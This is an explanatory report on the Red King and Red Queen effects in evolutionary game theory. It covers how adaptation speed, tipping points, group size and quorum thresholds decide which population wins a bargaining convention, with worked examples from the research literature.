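# When Faster Adaptation Wins a Bargaining Convention (Reversals of the Red King Effect)

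## Why the slower population can get the larger share

The Red King effect is a result in evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how strategies spread when the success of each depends on what others do. When two populations both gain from dealing with each other but disagree about how to split the gains, the one that adapts more slowly is, under some conditions, more likely to end up with the larger share. Under other conditions the faster population is more likely to get it, which researchers call the Red Queen effect. Biologists first worked out the theory for pairs of species, such as ants and the caterpillars they guard. Philosophers have since applied it to human groups that settle on customs about who gets what.

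### A division with more than one stable outcome

Suppose two people have 10 units to divide, and each names a demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. If they add up to more, there is no deal and both get a poor payoff, possibly nothing. This is the Nash demand game. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor 2017) uses a version with a Low demand L and a High demand H, where L + H = 10 and L is less than 5, such as 3 and 7 or 1 and 9.

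Now suppose the two people come from two large populations, and a member of one always bargains with a member of the other. Each can demand 3 or 7, and both get nothing if the deal fails. If everyone in population 1 demands 7 and everyone in population 2 demands 3, nobody gains by changing. A member of population 1 who switched to 3 would get 3 instead of 7, and a member of population 2 who switched to 7 would get nothing instead of 3. The pattern is therefore a convention, meaning that each population reliably makes one demand of the other. The reverse, in which population 2 demands 7 and population 1 demands 3, is equally stable. Each population prefers the convention in which it is the demanding side and the other is the accommodating side. O'Connor's version also allows a demand of 5, which adds an even split as a third convention, but the conflict over the other two remains.

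Which convention comes first matters a good deal. Young, Epstein and Axtell (2000) showed in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* that such conventions can grow out of many separate encounters between individuals and then sustain themselves for long periods, even when they began by chance and have no other justification.

Most of the theory uses a smaller game with two strategies. Population 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

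| | Population 2 accommodates | Population 2 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 accommodates | k, k | 1, 2 |
| Population 1 demands | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The conventions are the two cells with payoffs of 2 and 1. Mutual demanding pays nothing. The remaining number, k, is what each side gets when both accommodate, and it can lie anywhere from 0 up to (but not including) 2. O'Connor sorts the possibilities as follows:

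- With k below 1 it is a coordination game. Two accommodators each get less than even the worse side of a convention gets, so both populations would rather be at either convention than miss it.
- With k equal to 1 it is a small demand game. An accommodator gets 1 whatever the partner does.
- With k between 1 and 2 it is a Hawk-Dove game, also known as the snowdrift game. An accommodator does better against another accommodator than against a demander, so the two sides' interests conflict more.

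The 10-unit division with only Low and High demands belongs with k = 1, because someone who demands Low gets L from any partner. If High is exactly twice Low (6⅔ and 3⅓), dividing every payoff by L gives the payoffs in the table.

### How populations reach a convention

The replicator dynamics are the standard equations for how the mix of strategies changes. In them, a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds its population's average. Strategies spread through offspring in biology, and O'Connor explains that in human groups they are usually taken to spread as people imitate successful members of their own group.

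Let x be the share of population 1 that demands and y the share of population 2 that demands. A demander in population 1 earns 2(1 − y) on average: 2 from each accommodator and nothing from anyone else. An accommodator earns k(1 − y) + y. The two equations then come to

rate of change of x = m · x(1 − x) · [2(1 − y) − k(1 − y) − y]

rate of change of y = n · y(1 − y) · [2(1 − x) − k(1 − x) − x]

The bracketed terms are the payoff advantage of demanding over accommodating. The multipliers m and n are the adaptation rates, which set how strongly each population responds to that advantage. If n is eight times m, the same payoff difference moves population 2 eight times as fast as population 1.

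From almost any starting mix, the two populations end at one of the two conventions and stay there. The set of starting mixes that leads to a convention is its basin of attraction. The two basins are the same size when the populations adapt at equal rates, but when the rates differ, the boundary between the basins bends and one of them grows. In most of the literature, a population "wins" if its preferred convention has the larger basin. It will then get its way more often if every starting mix is equally likely, though it can still lose from a particular starting point.

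Some models of human bargaining replace imitation with memory-based best response, in which each agent remembers the last several demands it faced from the other group and makes the demand that does best against them. An agent whose last ten partners all demanded 7 will demand 3.

### The Red Queen and the case for speed

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen named a hypothesis after her in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record, where a group's chance of extinction seemed not to depend on how long it had existed. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarises the hypothesis as the idea that other species counter each adaptation with their own, so a species has to keep evolving to hold its position, and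 average relative fitness does not rise. The fossil pattern remains controversial, but the idea of perpetual coevolution lasted, and research on it came to focus on hosts and parasites, where selection is usually about equally strong on both sides.

Van Valen claimed that species must keep adapting just to hold their position. The claim that the faster-adapting side gains an advantage is narrower, and it fits arms races. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, explain why with a game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. If every parasite can get past the hosts' current defence, a host with a different defence does better, so that defence spreads. Parasites that can beat the new defence then spread, and the hosts have to change again. This cycle never settles, and the side that responds sooner spends more of its time ahead.

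In the replicator equations, populations stop adapting once they reach a bargaining convention, so the speed of adaptation matters only because it affects which convention they reach.

### Bergstrom and Lachmann's result

The arms-race picture leaves out mutualisms, relationships from which both species benefit. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) asked how the partners in a mutualism come to divide the benefits, and whether evolving faster gets a species a larger share. A University of Washington press release on the work, *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002), gives the example of ants and lycaenid caterpillars. The ants protect the caterpillars from parasites, and the caterpillars spend much of their energy producing a sugary, protein-rich food for the ants. Both benefit, but the ants would like more food and the caterpillars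 would like to make less.

Bergstrom and Lachmann modelled this with the two-strategy game and the replicator equations, assuming infinitely large populations and no mutation. They found that the slowly evolving species is likely to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) reproduced the result with payoffs equivalent to k = 1.5. When both species evolved at the same speed, the two basins were the same size. When one evolved at an eighth of the other's speed, the slower species' preferred convention had a much larger basin. O'Connor also found that the slower population was more likely to end up demanding 6 in a 10-unit game with demands of 4, 5 and 6. The advantage levelled off as the speed gap widened to tenfold, because the shape of the game limits how far the boundary between basins can bend.

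The slow population can gain because the fast one shifts towards accommodating sooner. Suppose k = 1.5, population 2 adapts eight times as fast as population 1, and half of each population starts out demanding. Demanding then has an average payoff of 1 and accommodating 1.25, so both populations begin to shift towards accommodating. By the time the share of demanders in the fast population has dropped from 50% to 33%, the share in the slow population has only dropped to about 49%. Two thirds of the fast population now accommodate, which is the slow population's tipping point, where both strategies give it the same payoff. Beyond this point, demanding gives the slow population a higher payoff, so it shifts back towards demanding. The fast population still faces many demanders, so it continues to shift towards accommodating. They end at the convention in which the slow population gets 2 and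 the fast population gets 1. The fast population always moved towards the strategy with the higher current payoff, but its average payoff fell from 1.125 to 1.

Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, a book chapter with the same main title as the journal article, attribute the advantage to commitment. A slowly evolving species can't easily change its behavior, which lets it commit to threats and so bargain more effectively. O'Connor illustrates this old idea from the study of bargaining with a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. Only the other driver can still turn, so that driver has to. Bergstrom said of the biological version in the press release that "species that evolve fast give in more to pressure than species that evolve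 slowly."

In the driving analogy, though, losing the steering wheel helps only a driver who is already pointed straight ahead. If the same example starts with just 10% of each population demanding, demanding at first yields 1.8 and accommodating 1.45, so both populations shift towards demanding. The fast population again moves sooner, and its demanders go from 10% to 33% while the slow population's go from 10% to about 11%. The slow population is still mostly accommodating, so it ends up with the smaller share. Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) describes both cases: many pairings of two selfish partners favour the slow species, and many pairings of two generous partners favour the fast one.

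So the Red King effect depends on populations starting more often from the first kind of mix than from the second. Bergstrom and Lachmann had another reason to expect this. A species grows best where it is selfish and its partner is generous, so most individuals of either species should come from places where their own kind is mostly selfish. When these individuals meet, selfishness is common on both sides. In their analysis, this kind of population structure magnifies the slow species' advantage. How much it matters in nature depends on how patchy the populations are and how much they mix.

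A slow side can also do well in a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party always saves something by helping less. In *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, Frean and Abraham (2004) used this game to simulate 100 hosts with 25 microbes living inside each, and let the microbes go through 25 generations for every replacement of a host. The microbes evolved to cooperate almost unconditionally, while the hosts evolved to give back just enough to keep that cooperation worthwhile. After about 20 host generations, the microbes' average payoff was less than a tenth of the hosts'. This supports the general idea that a slow party can leave a fast one to do the adjusting. But the hosts had to be able to reward each microbe according to its own behaviour, which is not possible in the two-strategy game. When hosts responded only to the average level of cooperation,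 both sides soon stopped cooperating.

In the University of Washington release, Bergstrom called the effect one building block and said much more work was needed to learn how far it shapes real mutualisms. He also did not expect natural selection to favour species that evolve slowly.

### The reversal inside the same model

The 2003 analysis already included the opposite result. Veller and colleagues restate it as follows: the slower population has the larger basin when k is above 1 and the smaller basin when k is below 1.

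Suppose k in the worked case falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while half of each population still starts out demanding and the eightfold speed gap stays the same. Demanding still has a payoff of 1, but the payoff from accommodating is now only 0.75, because two accommodators who meet get less. Both populations therefore shift towards demanding. By the time the fast population has moved from 50% to 60% demanders, the slow one has reached only about 51%. At that point, demanding no longer has the higher payoff for the slow population, so it shifts to accommodating and the fast population takes the larger share. The fast population moves sooner towards whichever strategy has the higher payoff at the start. Raising k makes that strategy accommodating for more of the possible starting mixes, and lowering k makes it demanding for more of them. At k = 1, the basins are equal at any combination of speeds.

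Veller and colleagues regard the game as a true mutualism only when k is below 1, since only then do both populations prefer either convention to either kind of mismatch. The faster population has the advantage in that range, which fits poorly with the headline finding that the slower population does better in mutualisms. The Red King result occurs in the Hawk-Dove range, where, as O'Connor notes, the interaction is not purely mutualistic. Knowing that both populations benefit from a relationship is therefore not enough to predict which of them speed will help, because the answer also depends on the payoffs from mismatches.

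### What to check, and in what order

Someone who wants to predict the outcome of a particular bargaining relationship can work through these questions:

1. Where is the tipping point? In the symmetric two-player game, the slower side has the advantage if more than half of the other population must accommodate before demanding pays, and the faster side has it if less than half is enough.
2. How many players meet at once, and how many of them must accommodate before anyone benefits? Gokhale and Traulsen kept the benefit, the cost and the eightfold speed gap but had 20 players interact in place of two, and the faster species came out ahead.
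3. Do the two sides have the same payoffs, including what each gets if there is no deal? Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that unequal payoffs can switch one effect to the other, and so can unequal numbers of partners.
4. How large are the populations, how much does chance affect them, and over what period does the outcome matter? Veller and colleagues found that many short-run results disappear or reverse in the long run when populations are finite.
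5. How does each side learn, and what does it demand at first? In O'Connor's simulations, a group that meets mostly High demands at the outset can lose by learning quickly, even with payoffs that would otherwise have favoured it.

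## Finding the tipping point that decides whether speed helps

In the earlier example with k = 1.5, the slow population turned back towards demanding once two thirds of the fast population accommodated. That share is the tipping point, p*, at which accommodating and demanding have equal payoffs. Two populations with the same payoffs have the same tipping point. If every starting mix is equally likely, speed helps when p* is below one half and hurts when it is above.

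### Calculating p*

Suppose a share p of the other population accommodates. In the two-strategy game, demanding pays 2p on average and accommodating pays kp + (1 − p). The two are equal when

2p = kp + 1 − p, which gives p* = 1/(3 − k)

The threshold p* is 2/3 at k = 1.5, 1/2 at k = 1 and 0.4 at k = 0.5. Demanding pays better than accommodating when more than p* of the other population accommodates, and worse when less than p* does.

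The 10-unit division with only two demands is simpler still. Low pays L whatever the partner does, and High pays H with probability p, so

L = pH, which gives p* = L/H

With demands of 4 and 6 the tipping point is 0.67, with 3 and 7 it is 0.43, and with 2 and 8 it is 0.25. It equals one half when High is twice Low, at L = 10/3. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, express the same condition using the share of the other side that demands High. The two demands are equally good when that share is 1 − L/H.

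Both formulas compare two advantages. Against a demander, accommodating avoids a failed deal, which makes it better than demanding by 1 in the two-strategy game and by L in the division. Against an accommodator, demanding is better by 2 − k and H − L respectively. The tipping point is the first advantage divided by the sum of the two, so it lies above one half when avoiding a failed deal is worth more than taking the larger share from an accommodator.

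This comparison is a more reliable guide to whether speed helps than the type of game. In the two-strategy table, every Hawk-Dove game (k between 1 and 2) has a tipping point above one half, but only because the table fixes the convention payoffs at 2 and 1 and the no-deal payoff at 0. Gokhale and Traulsen use a two-player Hawk-Dove game in which a single accommodator produces a benefit b for both sides at a cost c, which two accommodators would split. Its tipping point is 2(b − c)/(2b − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, this is 2/3, and the payoffs are those of k = 1.5. With b = 1.2 and c = 1, the game is still Hawk-Dove, but the tipping point is 0.29 and the faster side has the advantage.

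### Four kinds of starting mix

A square containing all the possible starting mixes helps show why one half is the dividing line. The horizontal position is the share of accommodators in the slow population, and the vertical position is the share in the fast one. A vertical and a horizontal line at p* divide the square into four quadrants, and which way each population first moves depends only on the quadrant.

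| Accommodators at the start | Slow population moves towards | Fast population moves towards | Who wins | Share of starts at p* = 2/3 | Share of starts at p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than p* in both | demanding | demanding | usually the fast side | 11% | 36% |
| Less than p* in both | accommodating | accommodating | usually the slow side | 44% | 16% |
| More than p* in the slow population only | accommodating | demanding | always the fast side | 22% | 24% |
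| More than p* in the fast population only | demanding | accommodating | always the slow side | 22% | 24% |

Speed makes no difference in the last two rows. For example, when k = 1.5, suppose 40% of the slow population and 80% of the fast population accommodate. The slow population faces mostly accommodators, so it earns 1.6 by demanding and 1.4 by accommodating. The fast population faces mostly demanders, so it earns 0.8 by demanding and 1.2 by accommodating. The slow population therefore shifts toward demanding and the fast population toward accommodating. Each shift reinforces the other, and the two populations move directly to the convention in which the slow population demands.

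When both populations contain many accommodators, both start moving towards demanding. The first to fall below p* accommodators makes demanding unprofitable for the other, which then moves back towards accommodating. The faster population usually reaches that point first and takes the larger share.

When both populations contain many demanders, both instead move towards accommodating. Once the proportion of accommodators in one population rises above p*, demanding becomes profitable for the other. The faster population usually crosses p* first, which leaves the larger share to the slower one.

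Gokhale and Traulsen explain the Red King effect by the relative sizes of these two quadrants. The quadrant with many demanders on both sides covers p*² of the square, and the one with many accommodators on both sides covers (1 − p*)². The two are equal at p* = 1/2. When p* is higher, the populations start more often in the first quadrant, where faster adaptation is a disadvantage, than in the second, where it is an advantage. When p* is lower, the reverse is true.

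In the earlier examples, half of each population accommodated at the start. That share is below the tipping point of 0.67 at k = 1.5, so the slow side won, but above the tipping point of 0.4 at k = 0.5, so the fast side won.

Gao and colleagues instead moved the tipping point by adding a reward for accommodators that grows with their number. In their multiplayer game, one species had an eightfold speed advantage. With no reward, the tipping point was below one half and the faster species had the larger basin. As they increased the reward, the tipping point rose past one half and the slower species gained the larger basin.

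### How much difference speed can make

Speed does not change the tipping point. The multipliers m and n change how quickly the populations respond to a payoff difference, and that difference is zero at the tipping point. The same holds in some quite different models. *From friend to foe and back* (Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff, 2025) models a host that evolves a better or worse ability to avoid harmful partners, while the partners evolve to give more or less help. Each side's speed multiplies the force of selection on its trait. The system can rest only where selection on both traits is zero, so changing the speeds does not move those resting points. The relative speed still influences whether the relationship turns from harmful to mutually beneficial or the reverse.

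This section uses the replicator equations to derive how far speed can shift the odds. The derivation was done for this report and is not a published result. It starts with the extreme case, in which the fast population adapts so quickly that the slow one hardly changes in the meantime.

If more than p* of the slow population accommodates at the start, demanding gives the fast population a higher payoff than accommodating, and almost all of it demands before the slow population has changed. The slow population then faces almost nothing but demanders, so it shifts further towards accommodating. This raises the fast population's payoff from demanding even more, and the fast population wins. If less than p* of the slow population accommodates at the start, the fast population quickly shifts to accommodating, the slow population responds by demanding, and the slow population wins.

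An extremely fast population therefore wins exactly when the share of accommodators in the slow population starts above p*, whatever the fast population's own starting mix. If that share is equally likely to start anywhere from 0 to 1, the fast population wins with probability 1 − p*.

| Game | p* | Share of starts an extremely fast population wins | Side that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.5 | 0.67 | 33% | slow |
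| k = 1 | 0.50 | 50% | neither |
| k = 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% | fast |
| Demands of 4 and 6 | 0.67 | 33% | slow |
| Demands of 3⅓ and 6⅔ | 0.50 | 50% | neither |
| Demands of 3 and 7 | 0.43 | 57% | fast |
| Demands of 2 and 8 | 0.25 | 75% | fast |

At equal speeds, each side wins from half of the starting points. As the speed gap widens, the fast side's share moves from one half towards 1 − p*. With k = 1.5, the fast population still wins from a third of the starting points even when the speed gap is enormous, because at those points the slow population is already accommodating enough to be exploited. The effect is therefore bounded under replicator dynamics. O'Connor gives the same reason in geometric terms. The boundary between the basins must pass through the central point where both populations are at p*, which limits how far it can bend.

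The games also differ in how often each side can win. In the two-strategy table, k cannot go below 0, so p* cannot go below one third, and the fast side can never win from more than two thirds of the starts. The slow side can win from nearly all of them, since p* approaches 1 as k approaches 2. In the two-demand division, the fast side wins from nearly every start when L is close to 0, and the slow side does when L is close to 5.

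For ordinary speed gaps, the boundary can be found exactly. Let s and f be the starting shares of accommodators in the slow and fast populations, and let the fast population adapt r times as quickly. Dividing one replicator equation by the other removes time, and integrating what remains gives a measure of how far a share q lies from the tipping point:

D(q) = p* ln(p*/q) + (1 − p*) ln[(1 − p*)/(1 − q)]

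D is zero at q = p* and grows as q moves away in either direction. In the two quadrants where the populations race each other, the boundary between the basins is the line where

D(f) = r · D(s)

The race ends in a tie only if the fast population starts r times as far from the tipping point as the slow one. At equal speeds, the boundary is the diagonal of the square, and the population that starts with more demanders wins.

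Suppose k = 1.5 and half of the slow population accommodates at the start. If the other population adapts at the same speed, it wins when less than half of its own members start out accommodating. If it adapts eight times as fast, it wins only when fewer than about 22% do, because it gives way more readily and so has to start out much more demanding.

At k = 1.5, the slow population wins from 50% of evenly spread starting points when both populations adapt at the same speed, about 56% when the other adapts three times as fast, and about 60% when it adapts eight times as fast. The limit is 67%, so a threefold gap already produces more than a third of the possible gain. O'Connor's plots show the same change between the equal-speed and threefold cases, as the straight boundary becomes curved and the fast population's preferred convention loses some of its basin.

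The payoffs enter the boundary formula only through the tipping point p*, so two games with the same p* have the same basins at every speed ratio, even if the amounts at stake are very different. For example, the division with demands of 4 and 6 has the same basins as the two-strategy game with k = 1.5. Doubling every payoff for both sides makes both populations respond faster but does not change the basins.

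### Adding an even split

People dividing 10 units can usually also ask for 5. O'Connor simulated this three-demand game, with demands of 4, 5 and 6, using a discrete-step version of the replicator dynamics. In each step, the slow population updated once and the fast one between 1 and 10 times, depending on the speed ratio. O'Connor recorded how many of 10,000 runs ended at each of the three conventions.

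The slower population's advantage in this game fits the two-demand formula, since the tipping point of 4/6 is above one half. O'Connor also reports that the effect reverses when L is below 3, so the faster population has the advantage with demands of 2, 5 and 8. The formula also predicts this, since the tipping point is then 0.25, which is below one half.

The two-demand formula puts the switch at L = 10/3, but in the three-demand game the switch happens at a lower L. For a division into 3 and 7 (L = 3), the two-demand tipping point is 0.43, which favours the faster side. When a demand of 5 was added, O'Connor's agent-based simulations still favoured the slower side at this division.

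Adding a demand of 5 makes High riskier. When only Low and High are possible and the other population is evenly split between them, High succeeds half the time, so it earns more than Low on average if H is more than twice L. With all three demands equally common, High succeeds only a third of the time, because it fails against 5 as well as against another High. H must then be more than three times L for High to earn more, which means L must be below 2.5. This explains why the switch happens at a lower L, but it doesn't give the exact point, because a population's best move may be towards 5. At L = 3, for example, with all three demands equally common, a demand of 5 earns 3.33 on average, Low earns 3 and High earns 2.33.

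When an even split is possible, L/H is a good guide to whether speed helps if it is well away from one half. If it is close to one half, a simulation with all the available demands is safer. The even split is also a third possible convention, so the fast side can get the larger share less often without getting the smaller share equally more often.

### When the two sides have different tipping points

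So far, a single p* has applied to both populations. If the populations differ in their payoffs or in how many partners they meet, each has its own tipping point, and comparing one number with one half is no longer enough to tell whether speed helps. Gao and colleagues warn that the quadrant method is invalid for such asymmetric games, and measure the basins with simulations instead.

One case from Gokhale and Traulsen shows the difficulty. They start from the game with k = 1.5 and an eightfold speed gap, then let each member of the fast species interact with two members of the slow species at once. The fast species now does better by demanding once about 44% of the slow species accommodates, down from 67%. The slow species' tipping point stays at 67%, so the two tipping points are on opposite sides of one half.

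The argument about extreme speed still works here, except that only the fast population's tipping point matters. An extremely fast population responds to the slow one according to its own tipping point, so by the time the slow population moves, the fast one is either nearly all demanders or nearly all accommodators. In this case the fast population would win from about 56% of evenly spread starting points, compared with 33% when both tipping points were 67%.

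Being fast reduces this species' advantage. If it were extremely slow instead, its partner would respond first, and the partner's tipping point of 67% would decide the outcome. The species would then win from 67% of the starts. It has the advantage at both extremes of speed because the two tipping points are unequal.

Two questions that have the same answer in a symmetric game therefore need separate answers in an asymmetric one. The first is which side is more likely to get its preferred convention at the actual speeds. The second is whether a side would do better or worse if its own speed changed. Equal speeds no longer give equal basins, so a faster side that usually wins may do so because of its payoffs. Answering the second question therefore requires comparing the same population at different speeds.

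### When some starting mixes are more likely than others

Comparing the tipping point with one half also assumes that every starting mix is equally likely. Real populations may bring habits from elsewhere that can put nearly all of the starts in one quadrant. The slow population's starting mix matters most when the speed gap is large. With k = 1.5, the tipping point is 0.67, which favours the slow side when starts are evenly spread. But if the slow population always starts with between 70% and 90% accommodators, an extremely fast population wins every time. If the slow population always starts with between 20% and 60%, the fast one never wins. In general, the fast side's chance of winning is the probability that the slow side starts above p*, which equals 1 − p* only when the starts are evenly spread.

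Amadae and Watts simulated Hawk-Dove bargaining from a range of starting conditions, with 200 agents divided into two groups that learned by memory-based best response. When the groups were unequal in size, members of the smaller group met the other group more often and so learned about it faster. Amadae and Watts moved the tipping point from 0.1 to 0.9 by changing the penalty for a clash between two demanders.

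One experiment covered the opening mixes evenly by varying each group's chance of demanding in steps of 0.1, from 0 to 1. As the test predicts, larger, slower-learning groups tended to win when p* was above one half, and smaller, faster-learning groups tended to win when it was below. Neither had an advantage when p* was exactly one half.

When every agent instead started with a 50% probability of demanding, the advantage still switched at a tipping point of one half, but the results were much more decisive. The four quadrants explain why. With a tipping point of 0.7, a start with half accommodators on both sides is always in the quadrant where both populations move towards accommodating, which favours the slower learners. With a tipping point of 0.3, it is always in the quadrant where both move towards demanding. Evenly spread starts include some from every quadrant, which weakens the advantage.

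Amadae and Watts reversed the result with a small change to the opening rule. Their agents expected the other group to demand half the time and opened with the best reply. The faster learners won when the tipping point was between 0.6 and 0.8, and the slower learners won when it was between 0.2 and 0.4. With a tipping point of 0.7, an agent who expects half of its partners to accommodate does better by accommodating too. Every agent reasons this way, so both groups open by accommodating, and each finds more accommodators than it expected. Demanding then becomes the better reply for both, and the faster learners switch to it first.

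## Counting the players and the quorum they need

Several ants usually guard one caterpillar, so the caterpillar deals with many partners at once while each ant deals with only one. Most of the tipping points calculated so far are for one-to-one encounters. When Gokhale and Traulsen increased the number of individuals in each encounter, the tipping point fell from well above one half to well below it.

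### The snowdrift game in groups

The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck in the snow. If either shovels, both get home, so each would rather the other did it, but shovelling alone is still better than staying stuck. Shovelling corresponds to accommodating, and waiting in the car corresponds to demanding.

In the group version, a member of one population meets d − 1 members of the other, which makes a group of d. Everyone in the group gets a benefit b if at least M of them accommodate, and the accommodators share a cost c. M is the quorum threshold. If j members of the group accommodate, the payoffs are:

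| | Quorum met (j ≥ M) | Quorum missed (j < M) |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodator | b − c/j | −c/M |
| Demander | b | 0 |

Accommodators who fall short of the quorum still pay, and they get nothing for it.

With d = 2, M = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, this is the two-strategy game with k = 1.5. Multiplying the payoffs by 10/3 turns it into a division of 10 units, where each convention gives one player 6⅔ and the other 3⅓, and two accommodators get 5 each. Larger groups do not divide a fixed sum, because an additional demander takes nothing away from the others.

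When M = 1, both conventions exist at every group size, and group size doesn't affect their payoffs. A member of the accommodating population meets only demanders, so it bears the whole cost and gets b − c = 1. A member of the demanding population gets b = 2.

Each player meets only members of the other population, so two ants guarding the same caterpillar don't affect each other's payoffs in this model. This matters a great deal for quorums.

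### How the tipping point falls as groups grow

Suppose M = 1 and a share p of the other population accommodates. A player who accommodates makes a difference only if nobody else in the group does, which has probability (1 − p)^(d−1). In that case accommodating brings a benefit b that would otherwise have been lost. The price is a share of the cost, and it averages c[1 − (1 − p)^d]/(dp). The two strategies pay equally when

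b(1 − p)^(d−1) = c[1 − (1 − p)^d]/(dp)

For pairs, the solution is the earlier formula p* = 2(b − c)/(2b − c). For groups of three it is

p* = [3(2b − c) − √(3c(4b − c))]/[2(3b − c)]

In groups of five or more the equation needs a numerical solution. With b = 2 and c = 1, the results are:

| Group size d | Tipping point p* | Chance at p* that no partner accommodates | Share of starts an extremely fast population wins |
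|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 31% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.26 | 30% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 29% | 87% |
| 20 | 0.063 | 29% | 94% |

The third column explains the second. Demanding is worth the risk as long as the chance of finding no accommodator stays below roughly 30%, whatever the size of the group. In a pair, this requires a population of mostly accommodators, but with 19 partners, a few accommodators in every hundred are enough.

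Suppose only 10% of the other population accommodates. In a pair, demanding earns 0.2 on average and accommodating earns 1.05. In a group of 20, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 19 partners accommodates, so demanding earns 1.73 and accommodating earns 1.56.

The lower tipping point explains why an eightfold speed gap favoured the slow side in Gokhale and Traulsen's pairs and the fast side in their groups of 20. In numerical integrations of the replicator equations from evenly spread starting mixes, the fast population wins from about 40% of starts in pairs and about 90% in groups of 20. With a tipping point of 0.063, 88% of the possible mixes lie in the quadrant where both populations first move towards demanding, and starting there favours the fast side.

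The reversal occurs with far fewer than twenty players. An interactive version of the model from Gokhale and Traulsen shows it with five players, and with these payoffs the tipping point is already below one half with three.

Larger groups have the same effect within a single population. *Gokhale and Traulsen*'s equation also describes a snowdrift game among members of one species, but in that game the population settles at the tipping point instead of moving away from it. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024) notes that the share of cooperators in such a game falls in proportion to 1/N as the group size N grows. The tipping point here falls in the same way, and is about 1.26/d for large groups when b is twice c.

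This cannot be inferred from the payoffs at the four corners of the game. In a group of 20, everyone gets 1.95 if all accommodate and nothing if all demand, while under either convention the demanding side still gets 2 and the accommodating side 1. Treating these payoffs as a two-player game with k = 1.95 gives a tipping point of 0.95, which strongly favours the slow side, but the true figure is 0.063. The two-player formula assumes that the payoff from demanding rises in a straight line with the share of accommodators, but in a large group most of the rise comes with the first few per cent.

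### How large the benefit has to be

Group size does not settle the matter alone, because a larger benefit makes a missed quorum more costly and so raises the tipping point. Setting p = 1/2 in the equation above gives the ratio of benefit to cost at which the advantage changes sides:

b/c = (2^d − 1)/d

The slow side has the advantage over an extremely fast one when b/c is above this threshold, and the fast side has it below. The threshold is 1.5 for pairs, 2.33 for groups of three, 6.2 for groups of five, about 102 for groups of ten and more than 52,000 for groups of 20.

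In groups of three with a benefit three times the cost, the tipping point is 0.58, which still favours the slower side. Max Planck Society's *Red King or Red Queen* (2012) therefore went too far in reporting that the Red King hypothesis is "only valid in pairwise mutualistic relationships". But if one accommodator is enough, the statement is close to true in practice for large groups, because the benefit would have to be very big to favour the slower side.

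Real groups also vary in size. Gokhale and Traulsen suggest using a species' mean group size as the number of players, but the mean can mislead. Suppose half of everyone's encounters are in pairs and half are in groups of 20. The mean size is 11, and a group of 11 has a tipping point of 0.12. Averaging the payoffs over the two kinds of encounter gives a tipping point of 0.61, which is close to the figure for pairs and on the other side of one half. When many people accommodate, one more makes little difference in a large group, because the benefit is almost certain and each share of the cost is small. The choice still matters in a pair, so pairs dominate the average. Anyone applying this check therefore needs the full distribution of group sizes.

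A few pairs among many large groups would not be enough. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* cites earlier work on a single population in which every group size up to some maximum was equally likely. The share of cooperators in that population fell to zero as the maximum rose.

### When one side meets more partners than the other

If members of population 1 play in groups of d₁ and members of population 2 in groups of d₂, each population's tipping point depends only on how many partners its own members meet. In the previous section's case, where d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 3, the fast population wins from about 61% of starting points at an eightfold speed gap, compared with about 40% in pairs. Gokhale and Traulsen conclude that a population at a disadvantage could offset it by changing either its group size or its speed.

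Gao and colleagues varied the numbers of players more widely, again with an eightfold gap and with b = 2, c = 1 and M = 1. They count only the partners, so their groups are one larger than their d. They held the fast species at eight individuals per interaction. The slow species had the larger basin when it contributed one individual, but the fast species did when the slow species contributed four.

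The first arrangement resembles a host with many small partners, such as a fig visited by several wasps. The second resembles plants and the fungi on their roots, where each plant hosts many fungi and each fungus can connect to several plants. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* suggests that the Red King hypothesis may need modifying for corals, since one colony interacts with a great many algal cells.

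Gao and colleagues found that the species with fewer participants gets more of the benefit even when both species adapt at the same speed. Each member of that species meets many partners, so it can demand safely even when accommodators are rare. The one-to-many result is therefore not, on its own, evidence that slowness helps the host.

Comparing extreme speeds separates the effect of group size from the effect of speed. As before, an extremely fast population wins with probability 1 minus its own tipping point, and an extremely slow one wins with probability equal to the other population's tipping point. So either population does better fast than slow when the two tipping points add up to less than 1. In a symmetric game, this means p* is below one half.

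| Partners met by each slow individual | Partners met by each fast individual | Tipping points (slow, fast) | Fast side wins if extremely fast | Same side would win if extremely slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67, 0.67 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67, 0.44 | 56% | 67% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.14, 0.67 | 33% | 14% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.14, 0.26 | 74% | 14% |

The third row shows the host with eight partners. The fast partners usually lose, but they would lose more often if they were slow. The host wins from 67% of the starts when it is extremely slow and would win from 86% if it were extremely fast. The slower side gets the larger share here because of how many partners it meets, despite being slow.

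The second row, the case from the previous section, is the opposite: there, speed holds back the side that usually wins.

### When one accommodator is not enough

A quorum can work against the effect of a larger group. The simplest example is the 10-unit division, but with each person now bargaining with two members of the other population at once. Someone who demands Low always gets L, and someone who demands High gets H only if enough of their two partners demand Low.

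| Demands | One partner | Two partners, one must demand Low | Two partners, both must demand Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

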